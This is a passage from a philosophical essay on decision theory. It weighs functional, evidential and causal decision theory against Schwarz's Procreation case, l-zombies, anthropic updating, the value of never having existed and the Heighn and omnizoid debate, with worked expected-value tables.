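EDT follows the naive Bayesian rule. CDT also updates, but it recommends against pressing the button, because pressing costs the woman a dollar and has no effect on whether humanity survived, however likely she thinks that is.

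Fallenstein concluded that updating is hopeless in general and that we should use updateless rules instead. Schwarz's Procreation case, published four years later, is awkward for that conclusion because the updateless rule gives the answer that most people find absurd. Counting absurd answers would not decide between EDT and FDT, since each gives one.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who defends EDT, thinks we shouldn't count these intuitions at all. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues that an intuition in favor of an act isn't itself a reason to choose it, though it can help us find a reason, which we then have to judge on its own merits. In the button case, the obvious reason to refuse is that pressing doesn't save anybody. In Procreation, the obvious reason to stay childless is that doing so doesn't stop the man from having been born. Both are the reason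 CDT gives, that one shouldn't give something up for a result one's act cannot bring about.

A defender of FDT can reply that the cases differ. Humanity's survival does not depend in any sense on how the woman reasons, so FDT gives her no reason to press the button. The man's birth did depend on the output of the function he is computing, if his father computed it too. This reply is consistent, but it means that the button case doesn't support FDT's advice in Procreation. Someone can reject EDT because of the button case and still think that the man can no more influence his father's past decision than the woman can influence humanity's survival.

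### Minds that nobody runs

Why should someone who knows that she exists choose as though she didn't know it? Fallenstein's answer uses an imaginary being called an *l-zombie*, short for "logical philosophical zombie". The ordinary zombie of philosophy is a body that behaves like a person but has no experiences. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. One can think of it as a computer program that would produce all of her thoughts if anybody ran it, but that nobody runs. Among the things it would produce is the thought "I think, therefore I am". (In a large enough universe every possible person may exist somewhere, in which case there are no l-zombies. Fallenstein thought this likely but not certain.)

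If an l-zombie's program concludes that she exists, the conclusion is false but harmless, because nobody actually has the thought. Everyone who does think "I exist" is right, so Fallenstein is willing to accept the inference as a way of forming beliefs. Acting on it is usually harmless too, because what a nonexistent person would do seldom affects anything.

The exceptions are cases in which a predictor acts on what the l-zombie would do. Suppose that Omega tossed its coin for counterfactual mugging a million years ago, and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Nobody alive has ever seen a green sky, so nobody ever had a reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein argued in 2010 that we therefore shouldn't pay, but had changed position by 2014. If the sky had turned green, the blue-sky versions of us would be l-zombies, and Omega's treatment of the real world would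 depend on what those l-zombies would have done. They reason as we do, so if we refuse to pay because we know the sky is blue, they would refuse too, and the people in the green-sky world would lose their reward.

Fallenstein adds that the right response is to make the updateless choice and be sad about it. In a version of the problem where the fate of humanity is at stake, the choice that does best over all the possible worlds destroys humanity in the world where somebody actually makes it.

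This is a better argument than dxu's claim that a blackmailed man might be merely hypothetical. Schwarz could answer dxu by saying that he was sure he was real, and Fallenstein agrees that he should be sure. But the argument works only if the woman identifies with her program rather than with the human being running it. The program is a piece of mathematics that is the same in both worlds, so it has no evidence about the color of the sky. The human being has seen that the sky is blue, so she can grant that her program has some influence in a world with a green sky and still ask why she should accept a loss for the sake of what happens there.

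Several readers doubted that a predictor could consult an l-zombie, because working out step by step what a program would do means running it, and then it isn't an l-zombie. Others replied that one can often predict a program's output from its record without running it. If it has returned 2 for 1, 10 for 5 and 200 for 100, it will probably return 20,000 for 10,000. That seems right, but it raises the same problem as MacAskill's Scottish and English players. If Omega only extrapolates from a pattern, its prediction may be merely correlated with the woman's reasoning rather than dependent on it.

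The l-zombie argument does not apply to Procreation. If the man's father had refused to have children, the man would be an l-zombie, but nobody would have consulted his reasoning. Only the father's reasoning would have mattered, and the father was a real person who rightly believed that he existed.

### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Fallenstein's woman knows that at most one person is in her situation. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong considers people who might have duplicates. He tries to find the right decision without first deciding what they should believe about how many duplicates there are or which one they are.

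In one of his cases, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one woman, and on tails it creates two in identical rooms. Each woman can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3, and the highest price she should pay seems to depend on who is right.

Armstrong's answer is that it depends on what she cares about. Let x be the price. If she wants to maximise the total gains of everyone the machine creates, she notices that on tails two women will make the same decision and both will profit:

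1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should therefore pay up to 67p. If she cares about the average gain instead, the expected value is 1/2 − x, and she should pay no more than 50p. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for tails, as would an outsider who didn't take anyone's existence as evidence.

The case is harder if the women are selfish, because there are two ways to define selfishness about worlds in which one doesn't exist. Suppose the two possible women are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and the machine is equally likely to create either if the coin lands heads. If Sleeping Beauty is what Armstrong calls physically selfish, a world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she values Snow White in that world, because Snow White would be exactly like her.

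| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish woman should pay up to 67p and the psychologically selfish one up to 50p. The amounts differ only because the two women value a world that lacks one of them differently. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who could redefine their selfishness would have a motive to.

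Under Armstrong's general theory, anthropic decision theory, an agent should use the outsider's probabilities. She should also treat her decision as linked to someone else's if the link is *self-confirming*, meaning it will hold if both people believe it does. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory. An outsider would give humanity the same 1/2 probability of surviving whatever the woman with the button does, so the woman should refuse.

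The theory's recommendation in Procreation is less clear. A self-confirming link between father and son would have to give both of them a reason to act alike. But a selfish father gains nothing from his son's decision, so believing in the link gives him no reason to have a child. Only a link to his own father could give him one, his father would need a link to the grandfather, and so on. This is artifax's regress again, and it can be avoided in the same way, by supposing a line of men who don't know their places in it.

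If we grant the link between the man's choice and his own existence, both kinds of selfishness give the same answer. A psychologically selfish man would also value his duplicates, but he has none if he was never born. Using the outsider's probabilities, he gets the same sum as FDT and has children.

A woman the machine has just created couldn't have committed herself to anything beforehand, but Armstrong argues that her lack of a history shouldn't affect her decision. If Sleeping Beauty had lived an ordinary life and then forgotten it, she wouldn't pay to recover her memories just to help her decide about a coupon. So two people who face the same options, with the same probabilities and consequences, should decide alike even if only one of them could have made a commitment beforehand.

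Under this principle, the advice to the sleepers would also apply to Prometheus's embryos. But the principle depends on commitments, which Armstrong limits to agents whose preferences stay the same. Selfish duplicates want different things, so Armstrong adds a principle about linked decisions for them, and concedes that a defender of CDT could reject it. The man in Procreation is selfish, so his case falls under this added principle, which has the least support. In a footnote, Armstrong also wonders whether a veil of ignorance (choosing as though one didn't know who one was) can be extended to ignorance of whether one exists. The man would have to extend it that far to follow an updateless rule.

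### A defense of updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) rejects the idea that we should choose our beliefs for the decisions they produce. It defends EDT agents who also treat their own existence and situation as evidence about the world. One way to do this is the self-indication assumption, which weights each world's probability by the number of people in it who have one's evidence. In the button case, each world has at most one person holding a button, so the assumption gives the naive Bayesian result.

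The best-known objection is that such agents will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Rachael Briggs gave an example involving Sleeping Beauty, who will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first time. With some convenient numbers, it goes like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before she sleeps | +$17 | −$14 |
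| Bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, she assigns tails a probability of 2/3 under the self-indication assumption. Using EDT, she also reasons that if she accepts the second bet now, she will accept it at her other waking too, so she expects 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67. She takes both bets and is certain to lose $2.

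DiGiovanni answers that she won't do this if she can plan ahead, because before she goes to sleep, EDT tells her to commit to turning down the second bet. If she can't commit, then on waking she has reason to think that tails is more likely, and the second bet isn't bad now just because an earlier plan would have ruled it out. According to DiGiovanni, a sure loss seen from an earlier perspective is irrelevant to someone who doesn't have that perspective. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, an agent who can commit beforehand should commit to paying, but one who is "born into" the problem shouldn't pay.

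Unlike Sleeping Beauty, who once occupied the earlier perspective and whose own money was at stake, the man in Procreation never occupied that perspective. DiGiovanni's defense is therefore strongest here, whatever we think of it in Sleeping Beauty's case.

Dai raised a different worry in the comments. Agents who can modify themselves will often have reason to become updateless, so most agents in the universe may eventually be descended from some that did. It would be odd if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni doesn't find this odd, because those agents' predecessors bound them to be updateless and nobody has bound DiGiovanni. Dai then asked why someone who goes updateless at forty should use the beliefs she has at forty rather than those she had at fifteen, since she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had thought of it. DiGiovanni answered that a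 mistake from the perspective of some hypothetical predecessor isn't a mistake from one's own. In Procreation, an updateless rule needs to go back to before the man was conceived, and it isn't obvious which beliefs it should use.

DiGiovanni also argues that what we believe shouldn't depend on what we value. The sure loss arises only for people who follow EDT and care about their other wakings. If this loss were a reason not to update, someone unsure whether EDT is correct, or how selfish to be, would have to adjust her beliefs about a coin to fit her views on those questions. DiGiovanni adds that EDT agents who don't update in this way can also suffer sure losses, as in an example by Vincent Conitzer.

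The defense has a consequence that is hard to accept. In a footnote, DiGiovanni accepts EDT's advice in a case called XOR Blackmail, where an honest predictor sends someone a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has happened, or she will pay. EDT tells her to pay, since paying would be evidence that the disaster has not happened. DiGiovanni points out that if the predictor is perfect, she cannot get the letter, refuse, and then find that there was no disaster. The button has the same structure, with humanity's extinction as the disaster, so DiGiovanni should also tell the woman to press, even though pressing obviously helps nobody. That would at least be consistent with the advice to pay in XOR Blackmail.

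### Is updating to blame?

Lukas Finnveden, who is sympathetic to EDT, found a case that makes updating look worse still. A woman cares only about how much money goes to a particular charity. She has $10, and can either donate it or buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply make copies of herself. Suppose that she buys the ticket and arranges for a win to create 1,000 copies of her, all of whom remember buying it but don't yet know the result. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability that she has won is then:

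(1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.91

She therefore expects the charity to get $91 if she follows this plan and $10 if she donates straight away. In fact, the plan will give the charity $1 on average. Like the naive Bayesian with the button, she has chosen a policy because of what it would lead her to believe.

In the spring of 2026, *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* described such results as "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". The natural remedy, keeping one's prior and never changing it, requires a complete prior, which no one with a limited brain has. People work out what they think about a question when it comes up, and their answers don't fit together perfectly. They need to reason and learn to build a prior at all, and Finnveden had found that even updating on a mathematical proof can produce the same kind of error.

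This is a problem for Procreation too. We have been giving the man a 99% prior probability that his father's choice matches his own. But he would have to construct that prior himself from things he has learned, while setting aside the fact that he was born, and he knows most of what he knows about his father only because he was born.

One participant in the discussion blamed the bad lottery plan on EDT rather than on updating. On this view, the mistake comes from evaluating acts by the news they bring. A theory that evaluates an act or an output by what it would change, such as FDT, could keep updating and avoid the mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer some support in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They agree with the philosopher David Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since FDT recommends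 the same choice there. The button is a better test because FDT and EDT recommend different choices.

In the button case, an agent makes the mistake only if they both choose acts for the news they bring and update on their own existence. An agent who chooses this way but doesn't update refuses to press the button, because refusing has an expected value of 500 and pressing has 499.5. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and updates also refuses. So we can't tell from this case whether to give up choosing acts for their news or updating on existence.

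Procreation seems to support updating, because the man gets the advice most people find sensible only if he updates. Updating can be combined with FDT's way of supposing that one's function gives a different output, but the order of the two steps matters. If agents first imagine the different output and then condition on what they have observed, the man stays childless, because he still exists in everything he imagines. But the woman presses the button, because in everything she imagines she is still holding it, and if she presses, that means humanity survived.

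If the agent updates first and then works out what would have been different, the woman refuses, because refusing would not change whether humanity survived. But if the man is 99% sure that his father followed FDT, he again concludes that refusing to have children would probably have prevented his own existence, so he has them. Neither order gives the answer most people want in both cases. CDT does, because it holds Omega's prediction and the father's decision fixed whatever the agent does now, but it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a hitchhiker who follows it is left in the desert.

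## What never having existed is worth to the chooser

FDT recommends that the man in Procreation have children only if he would rather live miserably with them than never have lived. Schwarz gives him this preference: "I highly value existing (even miserably existing)". The preference is easy to accept because most people are glad to be alive, but not every way of being glad to be alive gives the man a reason to have children.

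### Dying and never having lived

A man may be glad to be alive only because he doesn't want to die. If he were lost in the desert, he would pay a great deal to be rescued. But not wanting to die gives him no reason to have children, because staying childless won't shorten his life. If his father had refused to have children, the son would never have existed, so nobody's life would have been cut short.

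*You're in Newcomb's Box* anticipates that some readers will say they would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. Its author thinks this distinction is probably useful but doesn't share the indifference. The author rates the universe higher for having them in it, and suspects that most people feel the same about themselves.

Procreation relies on this preference for a world that contains oneself, which has little to do with the fear of death. A man can be terrified of dying but not care at all that he might never have been conceived, while a woman of ninety can be ready to die and very pleased to have lived. If both had faced Schwarz's problem when young, FDT could have given the woman a reason to have children, but not the man.

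### How the verdict depends on the value of never existing

Let N be the value the man puts on never having existed, M the value of his life with children and H the value of his life without them. Let a be the probability that his father's choice matches FDT's output. If the father can err in both directions, as in Heighn's calculation, the two outputs are worth:

Have children: aM + (1 − a)N

No children: aN + (1 − a)H

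FDT therefore recommends having children when

a(M − N) > (1 − a)(H − N)

When the father's choice matches the man's, having children gives the man a miserable life instead of none, a gain of M − N. When it doesn't match, not having children gives him a happy life instead of none, a gain of H − N. If a father who did not follow FDT would have had children anyway, having children is the better choice when d > (H − M)/(H − N), where d is the probability that the father followed FDT.

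Heighn sets H at 1,000,000, M at 100,000 and N at 0. Keeping the first two and changing N gives these thresholds:

| Value of never existing | Dependence needed, if the father can err both ways | Dependence needed, if a father without FDT had children anyway |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000,000 | 52.1% | 8.2% |
| −1,000,000 | 64.5% | 45% |
| 0 | 90.9% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 95% | 94.7% |
| 90,000 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
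| 100,000 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

As N rises towards M, the man has less to lose by never having existed, and the argument works only if the dependence is almost perfect. With Heighn's 99%, the recommendation changes to staying childless once N passes about 90,800. This can happen even if the man thinks a miserable life is slightly better than none.

Lowering N strengthens the argument, but if the father can err in either direction, the threshold never falls below 50%. At 50%, the father's choice matches FDT's output no more often than a coin toss would.

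*You're in Newcomb's Box* advises against obeying natural selection without limit "unless you consider never having existed to be infinitely bad". Suppose N is infinitely bad in Procreation. If the father can err both ways, each output leaves some chance that the man never exists, so both totals are minus infinity and FDT can't rank them. If instead a father without FDT would have had children anyway, the slightest dependence of the father's choice on FDT would justify any finite sacrifice.

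### Why the zero point matters

In expected utility theory, it normally doesn't matter which outcome has a utility of 0. The probabilities of an act's outcomes add up to 1, so adding 500 to the utility of every outcome adds 500 to the value of every act and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. The condition above is also unaffected, because it contains only differences between utilities. Heighn could have set N at 500 instead of 0, as long as M and H also went up by 500. The substantive assumption is that never existing has a utility 100,000 lower than a miserable life.

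The zero point of the utility scale matters for any rule that assigns 0 to every world without the agent, as the pseudo-Bayesian rule does. Suppose Omega will create a woman if and only if it predicts that she would press a button. The rule scores pressing at the utility of the world with her in it, and refusing at 0, so it recommends pressing exactly when that world's utility is above 0.

Suppose she values the world at 500 if she is in it and at 600 if she isn't, perhaps because someone happier would have her place. She should refuse by her own standards, but the rule recommends pressing because 500 is more than 0. Subtracting 700 from both values gives −200 and −100. Her preferences are the same as before, but the rule now recommends refusing.

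CDT and EDT don't need a value for N because the man exists in every possibility they compare. FDT needs one, and it is unclear how he could find it. Decision theorists often measure utilities by asking people which gambles they would accept. Here the man would have to say how large a chance of never having existed he would accept for a happy life without children, if the alternative were certain misery with them. On Heighn's values, he would accept a chance of up to 90%. If a childless life is worth 10,000,000 to him and one with children 9,100,000, he would accept only 9%. Most people would probably struggle to name a figure, because they have experience with risks to their money and health, but nobody has experienced losing a gamble of this kind.

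### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

If the man cares only about his own good, N should measure how good or bad never existing would be *for him*. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing can be good or bad for someone. *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the puzzle with someone who would not have been born without the First World War. If she has a good life, the war seems to have been better for her, yet without it she would not have existed to be worse off.

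The philosopher John Broome argues that it can't be better for a woman to live than never to have lived. If it were, never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".

In *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Roussos and Bowman, 2021), Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert reply that this argument proves too much. Suppose Connie doesn't exist but might have, with a well-being of 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Both sides of the dispute want to hold that the first world is better for her than the second. But if nothing can be better for someone who doesn't exist, then the first world isn't better for Connie. And if what is better for a person doesn't depend on which world is real, then the first world isn't better for her even if she lives in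 it. The same reasoning applies to everyone who might not have existed, so no possible world could be better than any other for any of us.

Greaves and Cusbert propose that when we call one world better for someone than another, we are comparing two ways things could go for her. A father who tells his daughter that beans are good for her means that her health would improve if she ate them, which can be true even if she never will. Never being born is also a way things could go for someone, which Greaves and Cusbert call a null life. Whether a null life is worse than a good one is then a question about value, which metaphysics can't settle.

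Greaves and Cusbert also consider a different argument for Broome's side. On this argument, one world is better for someone than another only if her well-being is higher in it, and someone who doesn't exist has no level of well-being, not even zero. They reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because Broome's opponents think either that a person who never exists has a well-being of zero or that the rule about levels has an exception for her. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that existing is ever better for someone. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* lists Greaves and Cusbert among those who think it can be, but in their 2021 essay they conclude only that the view is coherent.

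If never existing can be ranked against living, it is natural to set the zero of well-being where a life is exactly as good for someone as never existing. The value of never existing, N, is then 0 by definition, and a self-interested man should prefer a miserable life to none only if that life is still worth living. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, uses "a miserable life" for one that is not worth living. If Schwarz's man were miserable in this sense, the value of his life, M, would be below 0, and under FDT he should stay childless. So he has to be miserable in a milder sense, with a life that is much worse than it could have been but still worth living.

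If Broome is right, a man who cares only about his own good has no value for N, not even 0. Without a number for N, FDT can't complete its calculation.

### Wanting to be part of the world

Procreation can still work even if Broome is right. In FDT's formula, an outcome's utility measures how much the agent wants it, whether or not it is good for him. People often want things that can't benefit them. For example, they may want their great-grandchildren to be happy, or a language to still have speakers in a thousand years. Similarly, a man can prefer a world that contains him without thinking he would have been worse off in one that didn't.

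But someone who ranks whole worlds may also care about other things in them, such as, in Schwarz's story, the happiness of the man's father. The man believes that his father faced the same choice, so having a son made his father miserable. On Heighn's values, the father would have gained 900,000 by staying childless. If the man gives his father's happiness a weight of w relative to his own, he should add 900,000w to the value of the world in which his father refused. When w is 1/9, this raises N from 0 to 100,000, the value of his own life with children. So if he cares about his father even a ninth as much as he cares about himself, FDT recommends that he stay childless however strong the dependence is.

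The man could avoid this by caring about nobody else and wanting only that the world contain him. That preference is possible but rather odd, because he would be giving up nine tenths of the value of his life for something that, if Broome is right, does him no good.

A man who doesn't mind whether he ever existed is harder to describe with a single number. N equals H if he is indifferent between never existing and a happy life, and M if he is indifferent between never existing and a miserable one. He can't be both, because he prefers the happy life. FDT recommends staying childless for any N from M to H, so we don't need to settle on a value for this choice.

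He might instead care how his life goes *if* he has one, without wanting to have one for its own sake. Frick defends a similar view about morality, on which our reasons to make people happy depend on their existing. On this view, we have strong reasons not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but none to create people just because they would be happy. Frick compares this to promising, where we should keep the promises we make but needn't make promises just so that we can keep them.

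Frick writes about what we owe to others, not about what a man should want for himself. But if the man took this attitude to his own life, he would compare the two outputs only by how well his life goes if he exists. He would then compare M with H and stay childless. No value of N represents this attitude in general, so FDT's formula would need changing to fit him.

### Bob the Jerk

The man in Procreation owes his existence to a real father. In June 2012, LessWrong users discussed a case where the agent already exists and could have owed her existence to someone else only in a different possible world. Omega gives a woman a machine that can create a man called Bob. Bob is a jerk who would make her life worse. But in some possible worlds, Bob exists and she doesn't, and he has a similar machine. He would use it to create her if and only if she would create him.

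One commenter worked out when she should accept the deal. Let Y be the value of a day without Bob and X the amount he would take away from it. Suppose she comes first in as many possible worlds as Bob does. If they both refuse, she exists in half of these worlds, and the average value is Y/2. If they both accept, she exists in all of them, and the average is Y − X. She should therefore create Bob only if Y is at least twice X. If a day without him is worth 100 and he takes away 30, accepting is worth 70 and refusing 50. If he takes away 60, accepting is worth 40, which is less than the 50 from refusing.

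This calculation also counts never existing as 0. If never existing is worth N instead, she should create him only if X is less than (Y − N)/2. If N is 50, refusing is worth 75, so she should no longer create a Bob who takes away 30.

Another commenter doubted that the chooser and Bob come first equally often. The only Bobs who matter are those who would examine her reasoning and create her if she would create them. A full description of such a Bob seems to include a description of her, which makes him much less likely than she is. If she comes first in a thousand worlds for every one where Bob does, she should accept only if he takes away less than 1/1,001 of the value of her day. The first commenter replied that she also has to describe Bob to consider the deal, and that a vaguer description would cover many more possible people. The two commenters didn't settle how likely Bob is.

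The doubter also imagined an Anti-Bob, who would create the woman if she *didn't* create Bob, and would create her and torture her forever if she did. If the woman takes Bob seriously, she should apparently take Anti-Bob seriously too. The two may not cancel exactly, because they can be equally easy to imagine without being equally likely, and the doubter thought Anti-Bob even less likely than Bob. Still, as with Prometheus and Epimetheus, the woman has no good reason to favor Bob without some evidence about who would be creating people.

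Bringing back Prometheus avoids the problem of how likely Bob is. Suppose he drew up a plan for the woman and a plan for Bob, then tossed a fair coin to decide which of them to create. He created her, and now lets her decide whether to create Bob too. A commenter pointed out that this version doesn't need Bob. Prometheus could ask her for $100 and tell her that, if the coin had landed the other way, he would have created her only if he expected her to pay. This is counterfactual mugging with existence as the prize. Under FDT, she should pay if she values existing over never existing by more than $100.

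Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, compares such deals to insurance against never existing, and argues that it always comes too late because nobody can commit to paying before she exists. In a counterfactual mugging that uses an arithmetic question instead of a coin, such as whether 17 × 19 is 323, the chooser at least has a moment to commit before she works out the answer.

Armstrong allows an exception for people who care what happens in worlds where they never existed, provided that those worlds are real. The woman could then have a reason to create Bob, in return for what the other Bobs do elsewhere. But she would have to want *other* worlds to contain her, as well as her own, and far fewer people want that than are glad to have been born. The man in Procreation may well not want it, and his own world already contains him.

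## Whether the comparison between decision theories is fair

Schwarz also uses Procreation to compare how followers of the two theories fare, and writes that in this case "FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents." That goes against Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, that FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and they find it strange that parents might hide decision theory textbooks because learning the "correct" theory would make their children do worse. If Schwarz is right, there is at least one choice for which parents should not want their children to learn FDT.

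### Changing the father's theory

Heighn agrees with Schwarz about the sons' lives but not about what they show. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that Schwarz has given CDT and FDT different problems, as if someone criticised CDT because EDT earns more in Newcomb's problem than CDT does in Parfit's Hitchhiker. An unsigned comment of January 2022 under Schwarz's post makes the same complaint, that a CDT son chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT son chooses between a bad life and none.

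On Heighn's values (1,000,000 for a childless life, 100,000 for a life with children and 0 for never existing), and with a father who follows FDT 99% of the time, the options look like this to a defender of FDT:

| | Have children | No children |
|---|---|---|
| FDT son of an FDT father | 99,000 | 10,000 |
| CDT son of an FDT father | 99,000 | 990,000 |

The CDT son does better when he refuses because his father's decision does not depend on CDT's output. But the table already describes the problem in FDT's terms. A defender of CDT would say that both sons have been born, so both choose between 100,000 and 1,000,000, and the FDT son picks the worse option. So whether the sons face the same problem depends on which theory we use to describe it.

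Heighn also thinks a different father would reverse the result. Heighn's first post in a five-post debate about FDT in 2023 with omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, describes ProcreationCDT, in which the father followed CDT. Heighn says FDT sons would then stay childless and live happily, while CDT sons would also refuse to have children and so would not exist.

This reversal doesn't work. A CDT father who dreads children is very unlikely to have a son, and equally unlikely whether that son would follow FDT or CDT. If he has a son by mistake, the son stays childless and happy under either theory. Heighn takes the FDT son's birth for granted but not the CDT son's, and the two theories tie if we treat both births the same way.

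The same holds for any version that gives every son the same kind of father. Sons are then born equally often whichever theory they follow, and those who stay childless have the best lives, so FDT can at most tie with CDT. FDT can win only if the father's theory changes with the son's.

### A thousand possible sons

Heighn offers Procreation\* as the fair version of the problem. The son again believes that his father faced the same choice, but now his father followed the same decision procedure as the son, whether that is FDT or CDT.

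Suppose each theory has 1,000 possible sons, and 99% of fathers do what their theory recommends. The FDT fathers have 990 sons, who go on to have children. The CDT fathers have ten sons by mistake, and these sons stay childless.

| | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sons | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sons who exist | 990 | 10 |
| Value of each son's life | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average among sons who exist | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
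| Average among possible sons | 99,000 | 10,000 |

CDT's average is ten times FDT's if we count only the sons who exist, but FDT's is almost ten times CDT's if we count all the sons who might have existed. Both calculations use the same lives, but the first leaves out the 990 CDT sons and ten FDT sons who were never born, while the second counts each of them as 0.

A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* thinks this sort of contest is easy to judge because the agents with the highest expected value win, and a trivial calculation shows that in Schwarz's case those are the agents who have children. The calculation is trivial once we include people who are never born, but a defender of CDT has no reason to include them.

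Leaving people out can give a silly result, though. Suppose 1,000 hitchhikers in the desert would pay the driver and 1,000 would not, and the driver reads them correctly 99% of the time. Of those who would pay, 990 reach the city and hand over $1,000 each. Of those who would not, ten reach the city and keep their money, and the other 990 die. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Parfit's desert as "stacked high with the corpses of such agents." The average among people who reach the city favours refusing only because it leaves out the refusers who died.

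The hitchhikers who died in the desert lost their lives, but it is much less clear that the unborn sons in Procreation\* lost anything. When a commenter suggested replacing Procreation with the hitchhiker case to avoid Heighn's complaint, the reply under omnizoid's last post was that the hitchhiker acts beforehand, so there is a time when she can try to be rational. The unborn sons never had such a time. Someone can therefore reject averaging over only the survivors in the hitchhiker case and still accept averaging over only the existing sons in Procreation\*.

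### Counting the fathers

Averaging over possible sons has a problem of its own, which is that it leaves out the fathers. In Procreation\* they follow the same theories as their sons and face the same choice, so their lives are just as good a test. Of 1,000 FDT fathers, 990 have a child and a life worth 100,000, and ten stay childless by mistake. Of 1,000 CDT fathers, 990 stay childless and happy. In millions, the totals are:

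| | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers | 109 | 991 |
| Sons | 99 | 10 |
| Both generations | 208 | 1,001 |

CDT now wins easily, even though the unborn sons still count as 0. An engineer who had to install one theory in two generations of men, and wanted to maximize their total welfare, would choose CDT.

A defender of FDT can object that this count starts too late, because the fathers' own existence depended on their fathers' choices. Suppose we count more generations, with at most one son for each man and the same 1% rate of mistakes in each generation. The CDT families have almost died out after two generations, and their total never gets much beyond 1,001 million. The FDT families add about 100 million with each generation and overtake them in the tenth. One commenter on Heighn's first debate post asked whether the son is dooming all his descendants to the same misery. He is, and FDT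 wins the longer count only because there are so many descendants.

In January 2019 Schwarz wrote that he could see no "meaningful statistical sense" in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. He was right about his own version. Every son in it has an FDT father, so 990 sons of each kind exist, and the CDT sons do better on both averages. In Procreation\*, FDT does better by some statistical measures and worse by others, so which theory does better depends on the measure one chooses.

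### "They could follow CDT"

Heighn said that FDT agents can't possibly do better than having children, given that the father followed FDT. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answered, "They could do better. They could follow CDT". Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that following CDT was not an option, because the question was only whether to have children. Omnizoid then said that they were disputing the advice to follow CDT, and that people who take it do better, since Heighn's agents are miserable and omnizoid's are not. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, Heighn called this a repetition and dropped the subject.

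Both of them have a point. People can't simply adopt a new decision theory, and someone replying to a comment on omnizoid's last post made much the same point from the other side, saying they could not simply choose to start believing FDT. But the FDT son doesn't need a new theory to be happy. He only needs to stay childless, which is one of his two options. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same reply to people who think Newcomb's problem is unfair to CDT. They argue that agents may have no say in which decision procedure they run but do have a say in what they do, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. If that answers the complaint about Newcomb's problem, it also answers the complaint that the comparison is unfair to the FDT son.

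Heighn would answer that the cases differ, because an FDT son whose theory told him to stay childless would probably not exist. That is true if we suppose that FDT itself gives a different answer, but not if we suppose only that this one son acts differently. Suppose somebody offers the son a pill that would turn him into a follower of CDT, and that his father never had such an offer. FDT's answer to "should I take the pill?" had no influence on the father, so FDT recommends taking it. The son becomes a CDT agent, stays childless and has a life worth 1,000,000. So if following CDT *were* an option for him alone, FDT would agree with omnizoid that he should.

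This exchange reflects a disagreement about what a decision theory is for. Heighn thinks that what sort of agent to be and what to do are the same question, because a person can do something only by having a decision procedure that produces that act. On this view, an act is wise exactly when it is wise to be an agent who does it. Omnizoid replies with cases where being rational makes a person worse off on any theory. If a demon tortures only very rational people, people are better off being irrational, but that doesn't make irrational acts rational.

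The demon case shows that the questions of what sort of agent to be and what to do can have different answers, but Heighn could call that case unfair. Schwarz's case is a better counterexample. If a man's father followed FDT, the best sort of son for him to be is one who stays childless. By Heighn's principle that what sort of agent to be settles what to do, the son should therefore stay childless, so FDT's recommendation to have children is wrong. Heighn can avoid this conclusion only by asking what sort of agent the father and the son should both be.

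*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* finds the same looseness in the original paper. MacAskill objects that "utility achieved" might be a standard for acts, agents, characters or decision procedures, and that these standards can give different verdicts. Rule-consequentialism, for instance, judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences. FDT might be a theory of this kind, but it doesn't judge the rule by how everyone who uses it fares. In Procreation\* the father and son both use the rule, and FDT scores its outputs by what the son gets, because he is the one deciding and cares only about himself.

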